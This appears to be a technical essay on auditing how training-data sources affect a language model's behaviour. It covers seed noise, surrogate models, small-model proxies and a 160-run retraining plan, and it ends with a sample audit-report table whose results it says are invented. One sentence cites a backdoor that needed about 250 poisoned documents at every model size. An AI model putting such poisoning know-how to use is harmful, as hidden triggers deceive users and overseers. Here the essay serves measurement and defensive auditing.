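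Fixing only one source of randomness may not reduce the variation between training runs much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter language model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each estimate comes from five models, so the differences between them are uncertain.

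Using the same seeds for both versions of the data can reduce the noise. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) compared two versions of a language model with three shared seeds, and pairing the runs by seed cut the standard deviation by about 30%. This roughly halves the number of runs needed for a given precision. With only three pairs, though, power was still low, since a difference had to exceed about 2.5 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Five pairs would lower that threshold to about 1.2. Pairing probably works best if the auditor leaves removed documents in place with a weight of zero, so that the other documents stay in the same batches.

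A few seeds are enough to detect some differences between datasets. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two cleaned web corpora. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, each with a standard deviation of about 0.004, and every run on the better corpus scored higher than every run on the other. For larger models, researchers often repeat only the most important comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used single runs for most of its experiments and three seeds for the setting on which its conclusions most depend. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the last few checkpoints of one run. This takes much less compute than training with several seeds, but it does not directly measure how much a different seed would change the result.

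### Surrogates and held-out removals

A surrogate is a fast model that predicts the output of training based on which sources were included. Linear datamodels are one kind. Once an auditor has fitted a surrogate to a few hundred retraining runs, computing Sobol indices from it takes almost no compute. Bertoluzza and colleagues used a surrogate for both their Sobol and Morris analyses. But the indices describe the surrogate, so they are only as accurate as its predictions.

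Engineers check those predictions on runs that they did not use for fitting. A common measure is

$$Q^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_j (y_j-\hat y_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_j$ is a measured output, $\hat y_j$ is its prediction and $\bar y$ is the average output. Iooss and Lemaître interpret $1-Q^2$ as the share of variance that the sensitivity analysis misses. For the cost of their river dyke, a linear surrogate fitted to 100 runs had a $Q^2$ of 75%, and a more flexible one had 99%. Most of the Sobol indices from the flexible surrogate were within 15% of the correct values. That model had five inputs and no noise. In training, seed noise limits the $Q^2$ that even a perfect surrogate can reach.

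A datamodel with more inputs needs more retraining runs. On Heidari and colleagues' 24-group arithmetic task, halving the number of retrained subsets from 1,024 to 512 raised the error of the datamodel that included pairs from 0.35 to 0.47. Adding triples made the error slightly worse with 512 subsets and slightly better with 1,024. In another test, with eight groups, they retrained on all 256 subsets, so they knew the exact interactions. A tensor network fitted to 64 of those subsets recovered the interactions among pairs and triples better than the alternatives. But no surrogate was best in every case, and one type of tensor network needs an ordering of the groups that suits their redundancy, which an auditor would not know in advance.

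Like a high LDS, a good $Q^2$ on random subsets is not enough, so the test set should also include coherent removals, such as all sources on one subject, all text from one author, or the sources with the most similar documents. The auditor should record the predictions before retraining.

However, correctly predicting the effect of one coherent removal is weak evidence. In the four-source example, the best additive surrogate over all 16 training sets gives A and B 20 points each. It correctly predicts that removing both will lower the rate by 40 points, but it also predicts that removing A alone will lower it by 20 points, when the true effect is zero. Testing single removals as well would reveal the interaction that the surrogate misses.

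Zhang and colleagues fit a surrogate without retraining for every subset. They estimate the result for each subset by approximating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. The estimates had an average error between 0.4% and 2.4% on four tasks. The method can reveal some redundancy, since the nine-copy model is also linear in its parameter, but it can't reveal interactions that arise when training moves the network far from where the approximation holds. An auditor could use it to choose which subsets to retrain on, but would still need to do the retraining.

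### Smaller models and shorter training

Pretraining a large language model 200 times would be too expensive, so an auditor would have to test a smaller model or a shorter stage of training. There is fairly good evidence that the overall effects of data carry over from small models to larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different data distributions. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly across these distributions with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. The correlation held even on some tests where the small models did no better than random guessing.

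The agreement was weaker for the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, on two question-answering tests. It also varied between individual test questions. Khaddaj and colleagues compared whole data distributions, so their results don't show whether interactions carry over from small models to large ones. If a larger model learns a fact from fewer documents, a small model could need both of two sources while a large one needs only one of them. The backdoor that took about 250 documents at every model size is encouraging, but it is only one kind of behavior.

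Training settings can change which dataset looks better, even at the same model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on a web dataset and on a more strictly deduplicated version. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which dataset gave the better model. They propose training the small model with a tiny learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the correlation between the small model's dataset rankings and those of a carefully tuned billion-parameter model to above 0.95.

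That remedy suits choosing between datasets but probably not testing for interactions. The reason is visible in a single training step on two sources with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. If the validation loss has gradient $g_v$ and Hessian $H_v$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes it by approximately

$$-\eta\,g_v^{\top}(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}(g_1+g_2)^{\top}H_v(g_1+g_2).$$

The first term is additive, and the interaction is $\eta^2 g_1^{\top}H_v g_2$. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 30 divides the additive term by 30 and the interaction by 900. Wang and colleagues' intuition for why the rankings become stable is that the first-order term dominates. A test for interactions at such a low learning rate could find none because the learning rate had suppressed them.

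Short training windows have a different limitation, which is that they leave out earlier training. If an auditor uses 100 steps from a late checkpoint to stand in for a whole run, the checkpoint may already have learned the behavior from B. Removing both A and B from the window might then change nothing, although removing them from the whole run would end the behavior. For fine-tuning data, the auditor can repeat the actual fine-tuning and measure the true removal effect for that stage. At least a few removals should therefore use the real model and the full training stage, including one expected from the smaller or shorter runs to have a large effect and one expected to have none.

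### A plan for 160 runs

For fine-tuning data from 20 sources, an auditor could divide the runs as follows.

1. Train on all the sources with five seeds to set the noise floor (5 runs).
2. Train without each source, on each source alone, and on none of them (41 runs).
3. Run four Morris trajectories (84 runs). Hold one back, and fit a surrogate to the other 109 runs so far.
4. Choose six joint removals, some because the surrogate predicts an interaction and others because the sources have similar content. Write down the predictions, then retrain with five seeds for each (30 runs).

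A source that the screen clears by mistake isn't tested again, and the same is true of a source wrongly left off a shortlist of high scores. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Morris screening that reduces this risk by taking more samples for the inputs that seem least important. An auditor with runs left over could use them to take more samples for sources near the noise floor.

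### What the audit report should state

Simulation engineers have standards for reporting how far others can trust a model. Barbedienne and colleagues compare several, including NASA's standard 7009B, which requires traceable data, validation and technical review. They find that these standards rely largely on what the model's supplier reports, and that others have limited means of checking it. An AI developer's report on its own training data would have the same weakness unless outsiders could inspect the runs or repeat some of them. A report on the plan described above might contain the following entries, in which the results are invented.

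| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Range of removals | Each of 20 sources removed and alone, random halves, and six joint removals |
| Measured output | Percentage of 1,000 answers judged harmful, with the questions and the judging rule |
| Training procedure | The full fine-tuning stage, with the remaining data repeated to keep the number of steps constant |
| Seeds | Five for the full set and the joint removals, one elsewhere; standard deviation of 3 points |
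| Error on held-out removals | $Q^2$ of 0.85 on random halves; largest error of 12 points on a joint removal |
| Interactions not tested | Most groups of three or more sources, and any redundancy with earlier training data |

The last entry limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the others. Twenty sources form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four, and the plan removes only a few of these from an otherwise complete training set. For the groups it does remove, the report should also give the smallest interaction that would have been detectable above noise.
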